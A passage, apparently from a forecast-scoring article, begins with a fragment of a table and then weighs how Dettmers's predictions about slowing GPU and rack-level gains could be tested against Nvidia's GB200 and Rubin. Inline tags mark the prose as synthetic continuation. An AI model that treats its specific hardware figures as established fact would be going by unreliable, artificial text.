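| Dettmers: one or two more years of scaling | December 2025 | End of 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Fu: newer chips will lead to better models | December 2025 | No date | Too vague to score |

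The 2020 forecast was wrong about the date but might still be right about how far hardware can improve. A GB200 does 8 times as many 16-bit operations a second as an A100, well below the hundredfold gain that Dettmers thought realistic. Training runs have grown over a thousandfold since 2020, but mostly because developers bought more chips.

The forecast about racks will be hard to score even in 2028, because Dettmers didn't say how to measure rack-level gains. One option would be to run the same model each year on racks with the same kind of chip and record the output per dollar. If output per dollar stopped rising, he would be right. If the chips changed too, it would be hard to tell whether a gain or a stall came from the chips or the racks.

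Dettmers's claim that buyers have already seen the last generation of significant improvement is easier to test. Epoch's series stops at the end of 2025, before Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. From the H100 to the GB200, 16-bit performance and memory bandwidth per dollar both roughly doubled. If Rubin improves both by less than about a fifth, at the prices buyers actually pay, his forecast will look right. Another doubling would refute it, but a higher 4-bit rating alone would not, because he expects Nvidia to advertise operations that memory can't support. A flat series during 2026 would also prove little, because price-performance was nearly flat for six quarters before Blackwell.
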